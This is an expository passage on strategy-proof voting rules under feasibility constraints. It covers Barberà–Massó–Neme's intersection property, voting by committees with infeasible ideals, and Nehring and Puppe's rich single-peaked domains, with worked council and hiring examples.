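If a council can afford a library or a pool but not both, voting on each project separately may produce a plan it cannot carry out. With the library as the first digit and the pool as the second, the feasible outcomes are 00, 10 and 01. Suppose each project needs only one vote out of three to pass. If one voter's peak is 10 and another's is 01, both projects pass, and the outcome is 11, which is infeasible.

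The two projects cannot both pass if each needs two of the three votes. Any two pairs of voters share a member, so both could pass only if some voter supported both. That voter's peak would be 11, which is not a permitted vote. The quotas don't have to be equal. The library could need one vote and the pool all three, since any voter who supports the library is also needed to pass the pool. In general, both projects never pass together as long as every winning coalition for the library shares a voter with every winning coalition for the pool.

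If the pool depends on changing rooms in the library building, the infeasible combination is 01 (the pool without the library) rather than 11, and every coalition that can pass the pool must also be able to pass the library. The same condition holds on a line, where a coalition that wins for "at least 7" must also win for "at least 5".

### The intersection property

Barberà, Massó and Neme (1997), in *Voting under constraints*, characterized the strategy-proof rules when the feasible outcomes are any set of points on a grid. Voters have multidimensional single-peaked preferences over the whole grid, but each voter's peak must be feasible. A rule that can produce every feasible outcome, and no others, is strategy-proof on this domain if and only if it is a generalized median voter scheme that satisfies their intersection property. Constraints therefore add no new kinds of rule and only exclude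 the schemes whose separate votes could combine into an infeasible outcome.

To state the property, take an infeasible point y. For each coordinate k, pick a coalition Rₖ that wins for "at least yₖ" and a coalition Lₖ that wins for "at most yₖ", which means that its members can keep the outcome from exceeding yₖ. Then, for any finite set S of feasible points,

⋂ over z in S of ( ⋃ of Lₖ over all k with zₖ > yₖ, together with ⋃ of Rₖ over all k with zₖ < yₖ ) ≠ ∅.

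Say that a point z fits a voter if it is at or above yₖ whenever the voter belongs to Rₖ, and at or below yₖ whenever the voter belongs to Lₖ. The large brackets contain the voters whom z does not fit. The property requires that every choice of coalitions leaves at least one voter whom no point in S fits. On a finite grid, it is enough to check the case where S contains all the feasible points.

To see why this keeps the outcome feasible, suppose the rule chose the infeasible point y. Let Rₖ be the voters whose peaks are at or above yₖ on coordinate k, and Lₖ those whose peaks are at or below it. These coalitions all win, because the outcome is y. But every voter's peak is a feasible point that fits the coalitions that voter belongs to, which contradicts the property. Conversely, if the property fails for some choice of winning coalitions, each voter has a point in S that fits the coalitions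 they belong to. If we make those points the voters' peaks, each Rₖ keeps the outcome at or above yₖ and each Lₖ keeps it at or below yₖ, so the rule chooses y.

In the first example, y is 11. The point 10 fits everyone outside the coalition for the pool, and 01 fits everyone outside the coalition for the library. If neither point fits a voter, that voter must belong to both coalitions, so the property again requires the coalitions to overlap. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe later found a simpler version of the property, based on "critical families", the smallest sets of features that cannot all occur together.

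### From separable to unrestricted preferences

The property's effect depends on which points are missing. Suppose a council with n voters is considering three projects and sets the same quota for each. The second column below shows the number of ways a voter with a feasible peak can strictly rank the feasible outcomes.

| Feasible sets of projects | Possible rankings | Votes each project may require |
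|---|---|---|
| Any | 384 of 40,320 | Any number from 1 to n |
| At most two projects | 144 of 5,040 | More than two-thirds of n |
| At most one project | 12 of 24 | More than half of n |
| Exactly one project | 6 of 6 | No quota works with two or more voters |

Single-peakedness restricts a ranking only where one feasible outcome lies between two others. As the feasible set loses points, fewer such cases remain, and voters may hold a larger share of all rankings. Barberà, Massó and Neme found that the intersection property becomes harder to satisfy as the domain of preferences grows. But removing points can also make the property easier to satisfy, because it limits the votes people can cast. For example, when the limit falls from two projects to one, nobody can vote for two, and the required quota drops from over two-thirds to over half.

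In the last row, no feasible outcome lies between two others, so preferences are unrestricted. Majority voting no longer works, because three voters with peaks 100, 010 and 001 would reject every project. Only a dictatorship works. Suppose a coalition votes for the first project and everyone else votes for the second. Exactly one must pass, so the coalition wins if and only if the others lose. The same is true for every pair of projects, so all three have the same winning coalitions, and whenever the electorate splits in two, exactly one side wins.

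Suppose A and B are winning coalitions, and that voters in both support the first project, the rest of A supports the second, and everyone outside A supports the third. The second group loses because it lies outside B, and the third loses because it lies outside A. Some project must pass, so the overlap of A and B must be a winning coalition. Taking overlaps repeatedly gives a smallest winning coalition, which is contained in all the others. If it had two or more members, any one of them would lose alone, so all the other voters together would win. This is impossible, because every winning coalition includes all members of the smallest one. The smallest winning coalition is therefore a single voter, who dictates the outcome.

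This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for three outcomes. For a larger number, we can give each outcome its own coordinate in the same way. Barberà, Massó and Neme obtain the theorem as a corollary and report that their results lead to impossibility theorems in most applications. Barberà also describes a conjecture by Faruk Gul in the other direction, that for any strategy-proof rule, we can place the possible outcomes on a grid so that the rule becomes a generalized median voter scheme and the voters' preferences become single-peaked. The outcomes would usually occupy only part of the grid, so the conjecture makes sense only with a theory of constraints.

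### Feasible regions of any shape

Border and Jordan asked what happens to their theorem for continuous space when some outcomes are infeasible, and doubted that a transparent description could cover every constraint. Barberà and colleagues answered part of the question in their 1998 paper on compact ranges. They allowed the feasible region to have any shape, convex or not, provided it is closed, bounded and full-dimensional. The last condition excludes regions with thin parts, such as a curve in the plane or an isolated point. If every voter's ideal point is feasible, the strategy-proof onto rules are again the generalized median voter schemes with the intersection property.

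The proof works with small boxes inside the region. If all the peaks lie in such a box, the outcome does too, so the theorem for boxes applies there. Barberà and colleagues then show that the winning coalitions in different boxes fit together into a single scheme, and use continuity to extend it to the boundary. A thin region contains no such boxes, so this proof does not cover it, but Barberà and colleagues expected similar results to hold there.

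One of their examples, with its numbers scaled up, concerns two amounts whose total may not exceed 8. Suppose three trustees are choosing how much to spend on books and on evening opening, and their peaks are (5, 2), (4, 2) and (2, 5). If each level of book spending needs two trustees' support and each level of evening spending needs only one's, the outcome is (4, 5), which costs 9. If both need two, the outcome is (4, 2), which is affordable.

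More generally, suppose there are m kinds of spending and every increase needs the support of Q of the n voters. When mQ > (m − 1)n, any m coalitions of Q voters share a member, so at least one voter wants at least as much of every item as the outcome provides. That voter's peak is within the budget, so the outcome is too. A bare majority is enough for two kinds of spending, but three kinds require more than two-thirds. Once there are at least as many kinds of spending as voters, every increase requires unanimity, and each item gets the smallest amount that any voter wants.

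A less conservative approach is to choose a box inside the feasible region, use any generalized median voter scheme within it, and require unanimity for the outcome to leave it. The trustees could let any one of them secure up to 4 for each kind of spending and require all three to agree to more. With the same peaks, the outcome would be (4, 4), which uses the whole budget. This method works for any convex region. For many irregular regions in the plane, Barberà and colleagues give one voter full control inside a box and require unanimity to leave it. They don't recommend this rule, but it shows that even a very irregular region need not make one voter a complete dictator.

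Some thin regions do produce a dictatorship. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers*, study outcomes on the boundary of a rounded solid or plane figure, such as a sphere or a circle. Each voter has a direction and prefers outcomes that lie further along it. On a circle, this means preferring outcomes closer to a favourite point. They prove that every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous reports is a dictatorship. If the rule may also choose points inside the figure, a fixed weighted average of the voters' favourite points is strategy-proof. Each voter wants to pull the average as far as possible in their own direction, and reporting their true favourite point does this best. The average of two different boundary points lies inside the figure, so the boundary constraint excludes this kind of compromise. The result does not contradict the 1998 theorem,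 because the preferences are different and the region is not full-dimensional.

### Voters whose ideal is infeasible

The assumption that every voter's ideal is feasible is reasonable when nobody could want the infeasible combinations. For example, a budget that is "at least 7" but not "at least 5" is contradictory, so it cannot be anyone's peak. The assumption may also hold if voters have already taken the cost of each plan into account. It fails for a fixed budget when people want more of everything. Barberà and colleagues avoid calling their triangular regions "budget sets" for this reason, and describe the assumption as a limitation of their analysis. The assumption also makes the set of permitted preferences depend on what is feasible. If a council's grant is cut, some voters' ideals become unaffordable, but those voters may still want the same things.

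On a line, we can do without the assumption. Suppose amounts strictly between 4 and 6 become infeasible. Voters' preferences over the remaining amounts are still single-peaked, so each voter can vote for their best remaining amount. Knowing a voter's ideal may not be enough to determine that amount. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010) show that if voters are indifferent between amounts equally far from their ideal, a median-like rule based on ideals alone can skip such gaps. A box-shaped feasible set in several dimensions causes no difficulty either, because each voter can vote for the point in the box nearest to their ideal.

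With other shapes, infeasible ideals can matter a great deal. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) uses the example of a voter who wants both the library and the pool and ranks the outcomes 11, 01, 10, 00. If 11 is infeasible, the voter's best feasible outcome is 01. The outcome 00 lies between 01 and 10, but the voter ranks it below both, so the preference is not single-peaked on the feasible outcomes.

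Majority voting on each project is then no longer strategy-proof. If a voter prefers 01 to 10 and 10 to 00, and the other two vote for 10 and 00, an honest vote for 01 gives each project one vote, so the council builds nothing. By voting for 10 instead, the voter gets the library. When ideals had to be feasible, voters could hold only four of the six rankings of 00, 10 and 01. Infeasible ideals add the two rankings that put 00 last, so the domain becomes unrestricted and only dictatorships remain strategy-proof.

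### Additive and separable preferences come apart

Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005), in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, worked out the general case in which a group chooses a set of projects and a voter's ideal set may be infeasible. They considered two domains, one with all additive preferences and one with all separable preferences. In both, every strategy-proof rule is still voting by committees, with each voter voting for their best feasible set. The permitted committees depend on how the collection of feasible sets divides into independent groups of projects.

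Suppose a council is considering a museum, a café and a park. The café can only go inside the museum, but the park is feasible with or without the other two. The museum and café form one group with three feasible combinations: neither, the museum alone, and both. The park forms a second group with two options. Barberà, Massó and Neme prove that any feasible set divides into the smallest possible groups of this kind in exactly one way.

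For additive preferences, they show that a group with three or more feasible combinations must have a dictator, but different groups may have different dictators. A group with only two combinations can use any vote between them in which extra support never hurts. In the example, one voter could control the museum and café while the whole council votes on the park. The proof finds three combinations in each larger group that voters may rank at the top in any order, and then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. (The paper also presents that theorem as a corollary of its result, but this is not an independent proof.)

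For separable preferences, almost all of these rules fail. If more than two outcomes are feasible, either one voter dictates the whole outcome or the constraint only requires some projects, excludes others, and lets the council combine the rest freely. The museum example therefore allows only dictatorships.

To see why, suppose there are two voters. Ann controls the museum and café, and the park needs both votes. Ann likes the café and the park but dislikes the museum, so her ideal set is infeasible. If the park is built, she would rather have both the café and the museum than neither, perhaps because people in the park would use the café. Without the park, she would rather have neither. Her preference is separable because she always likes the café and always dislikes the museum. Her best feasible set contains all three projects.

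Suppose Bob votes for the museum and café but against the park. If Ann votes honestly, the park fails and she gets the museum and café. She would rather have none of the projects, and she can bring that about by voting against all three. If her preferences were additive, the park could not affect how she compares "museum and café" with "neither", and she would have no reason to lie. The problem also disappears if her ideal is feasible, because her favourite combination for the museum and café is then best for her whether or not the park goes ahead.

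Without constraints, additive and separable preferences lead to the same rules, so the gap between them under constraints was the most surprising finding of the 2005 paper. Barberà, Massó and Neme let voters have any additive or any separable preference, so their negative results don't exclude better rules for a council whose members' preferences are more limited.

Later work extended these results from yes-or-no projects to categories with several options. *Strategy-proof allocation of multiple public goods* (Svensson and Torstensson) allows any ranking of the options within each category and assumes separability between categories. The possible outcomes again divide uniquely into independent groups, and each group has a dictator. *Strategy-proof voting for multiple public goods* (Reffgen and Svensson, 2012) describes all strategy-proof rules for any feasible set of combinations, under additive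 preferences and two versions of separability.

Lotteries do not avoid the negative result for separable preferences. Roy and Sadhukhan (2023), in *Committee formation under constraints through randomized voting rules on separable domains*, consider rules that choose a committee from a list of candidates and may use chance. When the constraint is not trivial, the only onto strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships, which draw one voter with fixed, possibly equal, probabilities and appoint that voter's favourite feasible committee. The result covers limits on committee size, such as a minimum or maximum number of members.

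## What is a rich single-peaked domain on an abstract space?

Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I*, found a single description that covers all the cases so far: lines, sets of projects, grids, and grids with missing points. They start with a finite set of feasible outcomes, without any axes, and describe each outcome by its properties, whereas Barberà, Massó and Neme started with a grid and removed the infeasible points. The properties determine which outcomes lie between which others, and this is enough to define single-peakedness.

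### Outcomes and their properties

A property is a set of outcomes that share a feature. For example, "costs at most 4 million" is the set of all plans that cost at most 4 million. A property space consists of at least three outcomes and a list of properties that meets three conditions:

- **H1:** At least one outcome has each property on the list.
- **H2:** If a property is on the list, so is its negation.
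- **H3:** For any two outcomes, the list contains a property that one has and the other lacks.

A property and its negation together form an issue. H1 and H2 exclude any property that all outcomes have, since its negation would be empty. H3 means that at most one outcome remains once every issue is settled.

Suppose a committee has three applicants and must appoint one or two of them. An outcome can be written as three digits, one per applicant, with 1 for "appoint" and 0 for "reject". The feasible outcomes are then 100, 110, 010, 011, 001 and 101, while 000 and 111 are infeasible. Each applicant is an issue with two properties, "appoint" and "reject", so there are three issues and six properties.

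An outcome y is between x and z if y has every property that x and z share. The outcomes 110 and 011 share only the appointment of the second applicant, so 010 is between them. The outcomes 110 and 001 share no properties, so every outcome is between them. By this definition, x and z are themselves between x and z.

A preference is generalized single-peaked if it ranks y above z whenever y is an outcome other than z that lies between the peak and z. A committee member with peak 110 must therefore rank 010 above 011, 100 above 101, and 001 last. This leaves six possible rankings.

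### Good and bad properties

We can also read the definition by calling a property good for a voter if the voter's peak has it, and bad otherwise. An outcome y is between the peak and z exactly when y has all of z's good properties. A generalized single-peaked preference therefore ranks y above z whenever y has all of z's good properties and at least one more.

Nehring and Puppe show that the converse also holds. A preference is generalized single-peaked if we can label one side of each issue good and the other bad so that extra good properties always make an outcome better and some outcome has all the good properties. That outcome is the peak.

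This imposes two restrictions on voters. Their opinion of a property cannot depend on which other properties it comes with, and the properties they like must be jointly possible. The second restriction excludes, by assumption, voters with infeasible ideals, such as a member who would like to appoint all three applicants.

### From a line to the unrestricted domain

The table applies the definitions to five spaces. The last column counts the strict rankings that are generalized single-peaked.

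| Space | Properties | Outcomes between x and z | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with six budgets | "At least w" and "at most w" | All budgets from x to z | 32 of 720 |
| Cube (three yes-or-no projects) | "Fund" and "don't fund" for each project | Those that match x and z wherever x and z agree | 384 of 40,320 |
| Grid, three by two | The properties of each coordinate | Those in the smallest box containing x and z | 52 of 720 |
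| 6-cycle (six outcomes in a circle) | Every half-circle of three consecutive outcomes | Those on a shortest path from x to z | 36 of 720 |
| Six outcomes with no structure | "Is w" and "is not w" for each outcome w | Only x and z | 720 of 720 |

Single-peaked preferences on an abstract space are the ordinary single-peaked preferences on the line, the separable preferences on the cube, and the multidimensional single-peaked preferences on the grid. We can combine any property spaces the way a grid combines lines, with y between x and z if it is between them on every coordinate.

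The committee with three applicants is an example of the 6-cycle. Its outcomes can be placed around a circle in the order 100, 110, 010, 011, 001, 101, so that each step changes the decision on one applicant. The outcomes that appoint the first applicant, 101, 100 and 110, form a half-circle, and each of the other properties also corresponds to a half-circle. A 6-cycle could also represent six sites on a ring road, for residents who prefer any site to the ones they would reach by driving past it. Residents wouldn't care about the half-circles themselves, but the half-circles still give the right notion of betweenness.

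In the last row, any two outcomes x and z share the property "is not w" for every other outcome w. An outcome between them must share these properties too, so it can only be x or z. Preferences are therefore unrestricted, as they were for a council that must fund exactly one project, and the setting of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a special case of generalized single-peakedness. Whether a domain that fits the framework allows good rules depends on the properties.

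Two outcomes are neighbours if no other outcome is between them. Connecting all neighbours gives a graph. In all five spaces, the outcomes between x and z are those on a shortest path from x to z, but this is not true of every space. Nehring and Puppe (2005), in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II*, consider a committee that must appoint at least one of three applicants but cannot appoint both of the first two, who are related. Its five outcomes form a ring: 100, 101, 001, 011, 010. The shortest path from 101 to 010 passes only through 100, but 101 and 010 have no property in common, so all five outcomes are between them.

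Any property space fits inside a cube with one axis for each issue. For example, the 6-cycle is a three-dimensional cube without two opposite corners. In this sense the framework is closely related to the earlier theory of constraints. Its main advantages over that theory are that it can handle much smaller sets of preferences and can start from preferences alone.

### The two richness conditions

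A domain that contains only some of the single-peaked preferences may still be large enough for the theory. Nehring and Puppe call it rich if it meets two conditions:

- **R1:** If x and y are neighbours, some preference in the domain ranks x first and y second.
- **R2:** If y is not between x and z, some preference in the domain has peak x and ranks z above y.

R2 means that voters with the same peak have no shared opinions beyond those that single-peakedness forces on them.

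Both conditions fail in the earlier example of a town where every voter cares more about the library than the playground. If the first digit stands for the library and the second for the playground, every voter with peak 01 ranks the outcomes 01, 00, 11, 10. R1 fails because 01 and 11 are neighbours, but nobody ranks 01 first and 11 second. R2 fails because 00 is not between 01 and 11, which both include the playground, but nobody with peak 01 prefers 11 to 00. Such a voter could have manipulated the rule in that example.

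R2 has the same role in the general theory. Suppose a rule depends only on peaks, and an extra supporter causes a property to be lost. That is, one voter's peak changes to an outcome p that has the property, and the result changes from x, which has it, to y, which does not. Since p and x share a property that y lacks, y is not between them. By R2, some preference with peak p ranks x above y, and a voter with that preference could gain by reporting the old peak. So under a strategy-proof rule, extra support never causes a property to be lost.

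R1 is mainly needed to prove that strategy-proof onto rules depend only on peaks. *On Top-connected Single-peaked and Partially Single-peaked Domains* (Achuthankutty and Roy, 2017) gives an example on a line of another kind of rule that is possible without R1. Suppose a committee is choosing a budget, and every member whose peak is 5 has 4 as their second choice. The rule selects member 1's peak unless that peak is 5. If it is 5, the rule selects 5 when all the other members prefer 5 to 4, and 4 otherwise.

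This rule is strategy-proof. The other members can only affect a choice between two outcomes, and when member 1 has peak 5 but does not get it, no lie can produce anything better than 4. But it is not one of the median-like rules. If all the other peaks are at 2, member 1 gets 6 by reporting 6, but only 4 by reporting 5. In both cases member 1 supports "at least 5" and the others oppose it, yet it passes only in the first. If member 1 had peak 5 and second choice 6, they would report 6, and the rule would no longer be strategy-proof. R1 requires the domain to include such a preference.

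On a line, R2 implies R1, because a voter with peak 5 who prefers 6 to 4 must rank 6 second. Achuthankutty and Roy prove that, on a line, the strategy-proof onto rules on a domain are exactly Moulin's median-like rules if and only if all its preferences are single-peaked and it satisfies R1, which they call top-connectedness. With 11 budget levels, 20 of the 1,024 single-peaked preferences can be enough. Nehring and Puppe's conditions are therefore stronger than necessary on a line, but they work for every property space.

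### Why small domains can be rich

A voter has additive preferences on a property space if they give each good property a positive weight and rank outcomes by total weight. The set of all such preferences is a rich domain.

- For R1, let x and y be neighbours. Take a voter with peak x who gives large weights to the properties that x and y share and tiny weights to the other good ones. Any third outcome lacks at least one of the shared properties, because otherwise it would be between x and y. It therefore loses a large weight, while y loses only tiny ones, so y comes second.
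- For R2, suppose y is not between x and z. Then x and z share a property that y lacks. If a voter with peak x gives this property more weight than all the others combined, they rank z above y.

With three projects, the additive rankings are therefore a rich domain, although they are only a quarter of the separable ones. Richness requires enough variety in the weights, but not every ranking that single-peakedness allows. On a grid, we can further require preferences to have diminishing returns in each coordinate. Nehring and Puppe show that the domain of all such preferences is still rich. This is useful because economists often assume such preferences, but few would expect to meet every multidimensional single-peaked preference.

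When outcomes have no structure, a domain is rich if it includes, for every ordered pair of outcomes, a preference that ranks them first and second. Ten outcomes have 3,628,800 strict rankings, but 90 well-chosen ones are enough to form a rich domain. Nehring and Puppe's results give the same strategy-proof onto rules for every rich domain on a given property space, so even with only those 90 rankings, every such rule is dictatorial. A large domain is not necessarily rich. For example, preferences fixed by distance from an ideal point can form a large domain that is not.

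### Starting from a list of preferences

So far we have chosen the properties first and then asked which preferences fit them. We can also start with a domain of strict preferences and ask whether it is a rich single-peaked domain for some list of properties. Nehring and Puppe's method is to read betweenness off the preferences. They say that y is between x and z if every preference in the domain with peak x ranks y above z. (As before, x and z also count as between themselves.)

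R2 then holds automatically, since if y is not between x and z, some voter with peak x must prefer z to y. But the resulting relation may not behave like betweenness. Nehring and Puppe's Theorem 1 states that suitable properties exist if and only if the domain passes the following tests:

1. **Symmetry.** If y is between x and z, it is also between z and x.
2. **Transitivity.** If v and w are both between x and z, so is everything between v and w.
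3. **Separation.** If y is not between x and z, we can divide the outcomes into two groups, with x and z in one and y in the other, so that each group contains everything between any two of its members.
4. **Peaks.** Every outcome is the peak of some preference.
5. **Closure.** If, for each other outcome w, some preference with peak x ranks y above w, then a single preference ranks x first and y second.

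The groups in the separation test are the properties we are looking for, and closure supplies R1.

When everyone in the town cares more about the library, the domain fails the symmetry test, so no list of properties can make it rich. Voters with peak 11 all rank 10 above 01, so 10 is between 11 and 01. But voters with peak 01 rank 11 above 10, so 10 is not between 01 and 11.

Transitivity can fail. Suppose three villages each have a road to both of two stations, and there are no other roads. Voters whose peak is a village prefer both stations to the other villages, and voters whose peak is a station prefer all the villages to the other station. Otherwise, any ranking is allowed. Both stations are then between any two villages, and every village is between the two stations. Transitivity would require the third village to be between the other two, but voters whose peak is one village can rank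 the remaining two in either order. So a graph can seem like a reasonable basis for single-peakedness without corresponding to any property space.

The closure test can fail even when voters disagree about everything except their peak. Suppose the voters with peak a have only two rankings, acbd and adbc. The first ranks b above d, and the second ranks b above c. R1 fails because neither ranking puts b second, even though nothing is between a and b.

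Nehring and Puppe's "doing the opposite" example passes all five tests. Every outcome has an opposite, and a voter prefers x to y exactly when they prefer the opposite of y to the opposite of x. If the outcomes are a, b, c and their opposites a′, b′, c′, one allowed ranking is a, b, c, c′, b′, a′. The top half determines the bottom half, so only 48 of the 720 rankings are allowed.

All voters with peak a rank a′ last, but any of the other four outcomes can come second. Every outcome is therefore between a and a′, but no other outcome is between two that are not opposites. The properties are the eight sets that contain exactly one outcome from each pair, such as {a, b, c′}. These sets have no obvious meaning and would be hard to guess from a description of the problem.

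Single-peakedness for these properties only requires a voter to rank the opposite of their peak last, which 144 rankings do. The 48 rankings in the example are a rich part of that domain, so both domains have the same strategy-proof onto rules. In the same way, additive preferences over public goods that share a fixed budget form a rich domain, and with three or more goods they too lead to dictatorship.

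More than one list of properties can fit a given domain. When the outcomes have no structure, for example, we could use every set of outcomes except the empty set and the full set, instead of only "is w" and "is not w". But Nehring and Puppe point out that every list that makes a given domain rich produces the same betweenness, so we can choose the most convenient one.

### Other meanings of richness

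Economists also use "rich" for several other conditions, which support different conclusions. The weakest common one is minimal richness, which requires every outcome to be some voter's peak. R1 implies minimal richness, but the converse is false. The town that cares most about the library is minimally rich with only four preferences and, as we saw, allows strategy-proof rules that do not split by project.

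Minimal richness can still be useful when combined with other assumptions. In *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, Puppe (2017) considers domains on which majority voting among an odd number of voters never produces a cycle. He proves that such a domain must be single-peaked on a line if it is minimally rich and connected and contains two completely reversed rankings. Without minimal richness, the domain could consist of the rankings abc, acb, cab and cba, which never put b first and are not single-peaked on any line.

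Minimal richness may also be enough to determine the preferences for which given rules are strategy-proof. *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (2026) shows that a domain is single-peaked on a given tree exactly when a family of rules on that tree, called extreme rules, is strategy-proof. Showing that no other rules are strategy-proof requires a domain with many more preferences.

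Connectedness, the other condition in Puppe's theorem, means that any preference in the domain can be turned into any other by repeatedly swapping two adjacent outcomes, without leaving the domain. Puppe interprets this as a kind of homogeneity, since opinions cannot form isolated clusters. Connectedness also matters for checking whether voters can gain by lying, which is easier if we only have to check lies that swap two adjacent outcomes. Chatterji and Zeng credit Sato with showing in 2013 that checking these lies is enough only if the domain satisfies a stricter form of connectedness. For any two preferences and any two outcomes, there must be a path between the preferences that swaps those outcomes at most once.

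Connectedness neither implies Nehring and Puppe's richness nor follows from it. The "doing the opposite" domain is rich but not connected, because a voter with the ranking a, b, c, c′, b′, a′ who swaps a and b must swap a′ and b′ at the same time. The seven rankings abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, cbda, cdba and dcba are connected and single-peaked on a line, but every voter with peak c prefers d to a, so R2 fails. R1 holds, so Achuthankutty and Roy's theorem still applies. Puppe warns that conditions like these are substantial assumptions even when they look technical. Each one needs to be justified by the application.

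Some conditions are designed to guarantee that strategy-proof rules depend only on peaks. Early proofs covered only particular models. Weymark's *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property* (2004) proposed a general strategy for cases where all voters have the same domain. Chatterji and Zeng's *On Random Social Choice Functions with the Tops-only Property* (2018) gave conditions, called the Interior and Exterior properties, that work even for rules that use lotteries. Their later paper on decisions with several components uses extended versions. The extended Interior property requires any two preferences with the same peak to be linked by small changes that never alter the peak. The extended Exterior property concerns preferences with different peaks. Its main requirement is like Sato's, except that a single step may also swap two options on one component throughout a separable ranking.

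These conditions do not involve betweenness, so they can apply to domains that are not single-peaked in any useful sense. They establish that a rule depends only on the peaks, but not how it must combine them. R1 and R2 lead to a full description of the rules only when a property space underlies the preferences.

*A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2022) uses weaker conditions. It requires a chain between any two outcomes such that each consecutive pair can swap first and second place while the rest of the ranking stays the same. It also requires two preferences that are exact reverses of each other and a technical condition on the outcomes at the ends of chains. These conditions are enough to classify the domains that allow rules other than dictatorship, without assuming single-peakedness in advance. Some of these domains have strategy-proof onto rules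 that depend on more than the peaks, which cannot happen on a rich single-peaked domain.

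## Which rules are strategy-proof on a rich single-peaked domain?

On every rich single-peaked domain, the strategy-proof onto rules decide each issue by a separate vote, which Nehring and Puppe call voting by issues. This includes voting by committees and generalized median voter schemes, and also applies to outcomes with no natural coordinates. The results of separate votes can contradict each other, so much of the theory is about which combinations of votes always give consistent results.

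### Voting by issues

Suppose a panel must hire at least one of three candidates. Each candidate is an issue, coded 1 for "hire" and 0 for "reject". Every combination except 000 is feasible, so there are seven outcomes.

Voting by issues works like voting by committees. Each panel member's peak serves as a ballot, and the outcome has a property if the property's supporters form a winning coalition. Each property and its negation have separate lists of winning coalitions. A coalition must win for a property exactly when the remaining voters do not win for its negation, so every issue has exactly one result. With three members, if two votes are enough to hire a candidate, two are also enough to reject, but if one vote is enough to hire, rejection needs all three.

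The results may still be incompatible. For example, if each candidate needs two votes and the peaks are 100, 010 and 001, the panel rejects everyone. A condition called the Intersection Property excludes rules that can fail this way. Nehring and Puppe's main theorem is that, on a rich single-peaked domain, an onto rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is voting by issues and satisfies the Intersection Property.

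On a line, this again gives the median-like rules. Jennings and colleagues find it less practical there to describe the rules by issues than by phantoms or grading curves, but they value the description by issues because it extends to other spaces.

### Extra support and honest voting

A peaks-only rule is monotone in properties if the outcome keeps a property whenever the peaks change but every voter who supported that property still does.

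On a rich domain, a peaks-only rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is monotone in properties. We have already seen that if extra support could hurt a property, then by R2 there would be a voter who gains by lying. For the other direction, suppose the rule is monotone and a voter with peak p gets x by being honest and y by lying. If p and y share a property, that property loses no support when the voter switches from the lie to the truth, because p has it. Since y has the property, monotonicity implies that x has it too. So x has every property that p and y share, and therefore lies between them. A voter with a single-peaked preference and peak p then likes x at least as much as y.

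Monotonicity also implies a separate vote on each property. If the same voters support a property at two profiles, applying monotonicity in both directions shows that either both outcomes have the property or neither does. The decision therefore depends only on who supports the property, and we can list the groups whose support is enough. Because the rule is onto, the whole electorate is always one of these groups. Any two outcomes differ in some property, so the results of all the votes identify a single outcome.

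### Why the rest of the ranking cannot matter

We still have to show that a strategy-proof onto rule on a rich domain depends only on peaks. Two voters, Ann and Bob, are enough to show the main idea. Bob's option set depends on Ann's report, and because the rule is strategy-proof, he gets his favourite outcome in that set. If Ann and Bob have the same peak, the rule must choose it, as in the proof for voting by committees.

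Suppose Bob can obtain y, and let y′ be a neighbour of y between y and Ann's peak. Then Bob can also obtain y′. If he could not, he could report a preference that ranks y′ first and y second, which R1 allows, and he would get y. If Ann reported the same preference, both reported peaks would be y′, so the outcome would be y′. Ann prefers y′ to y, so she would gain by lying, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

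Now suppose Ann has two possible preferences with the same peak x, and Bob can obtain y against the first but not against the second. We can choose y so that no other such outcome lies between x and y. Let y′ be a neighbour of y that lies between x and y, possibly x itself. Bob can obtain y′ against both of Ann's preferences. If he ranks y first and y′ second, he gets y against her first preference and y′ against her second. Ann prefers y′ to y under both preferences, so when she has the first, she gains by reporting the second.

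Strategy-proofness excludes this, so both of Ann's preferences leave Bob the same options. He chooses the same favourite from them, and the outcome does not change. The outcome therefore depends on Ann's preference only through her peak, and by the same argument it depends on Bob's only through his.

For more voters, Nehring and Puppe use induction, adapting Barberà, Massó and Neme's 1997 proof for the domain of all single-peaked preferences. They fix Ann's report and treat the rule as a smaller one for everyone else, limited to the outcomes that the others can still reach together. They then treat the others as one voter, Bob, by giving them all the same preference, which shows that this set depends only on Ann's peak. The induction also requires the others' preferences to remain single-peaked when restricted to the set, and they do because the set has a special shape.

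### Gated option sets

A set of outcomes is gated if, for every outcome x, some member of the set lies between x and every member of the set. This member is called the gate from x. On a line, the interval from 4 to 8 is gated. The gate from 2 is 4, and the gate from 6 is 6. On a grid, every box is gated, and the gate from x is the point in the box closest to x on each coordinate.

If a peaks-only rule is strategy-proof on a rich domain, each voter's option set is gated. Let g be the outcome that a voter with peak x gets by reporting honestly. If g were not between x and some other option z, then by R2 some preference with peak x would rank z above g. A voter with that preference would also get g by reporting honestly, since the rule depends only on peaks, and would gain by misreporting to get z.

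The gate is therefore the best option for every voter with that peak, whatever the rest of their ranking. So when the available outcomes shrink to a gated set, each voter's gate becomes their new peak, which makes the induction work.

Gates also show how the structure of a space limits the ways voters can share power. Suppose the outcomes have no structure, so that no third outcome lies between any two. Then a gated set with at least two members y and z must contain every outcome. If it left out some x, the gate from x would have to be between x and y, so it would be y, but by the same reasoning it would also be z, which is impossible. At any profile, each voter therefore has either no influence or a free choice of every outcome. Nehring and Puppe prove that when a space has no gated sets except single outcomes and the whole space, every strategy-proof onto rule is dictatorial. This covers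 the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and also the "doing the opposite" preferences, where dictatorship is much harder to guess.

### When separate votes contradict each other

A critical family is a set of properties that cannot all hold at once, but can if we drop any one of them. A property and its negation always form a critical family. In the hiring example, the only other critical family consists of the three rejections. On a line, "at least 7" and "at most 4" form a critical family. Critical families express the implications between properties. For example, rejecting two of the three candidates implies hiring the third.

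The Intersection Property requires winning coalitions for the members of a critical family always to share a voter. In symbols, if {G₁, …, G_l} is a critical family and W_j is any winning coalition for G_j, then

W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ W_l ≠ ∅.

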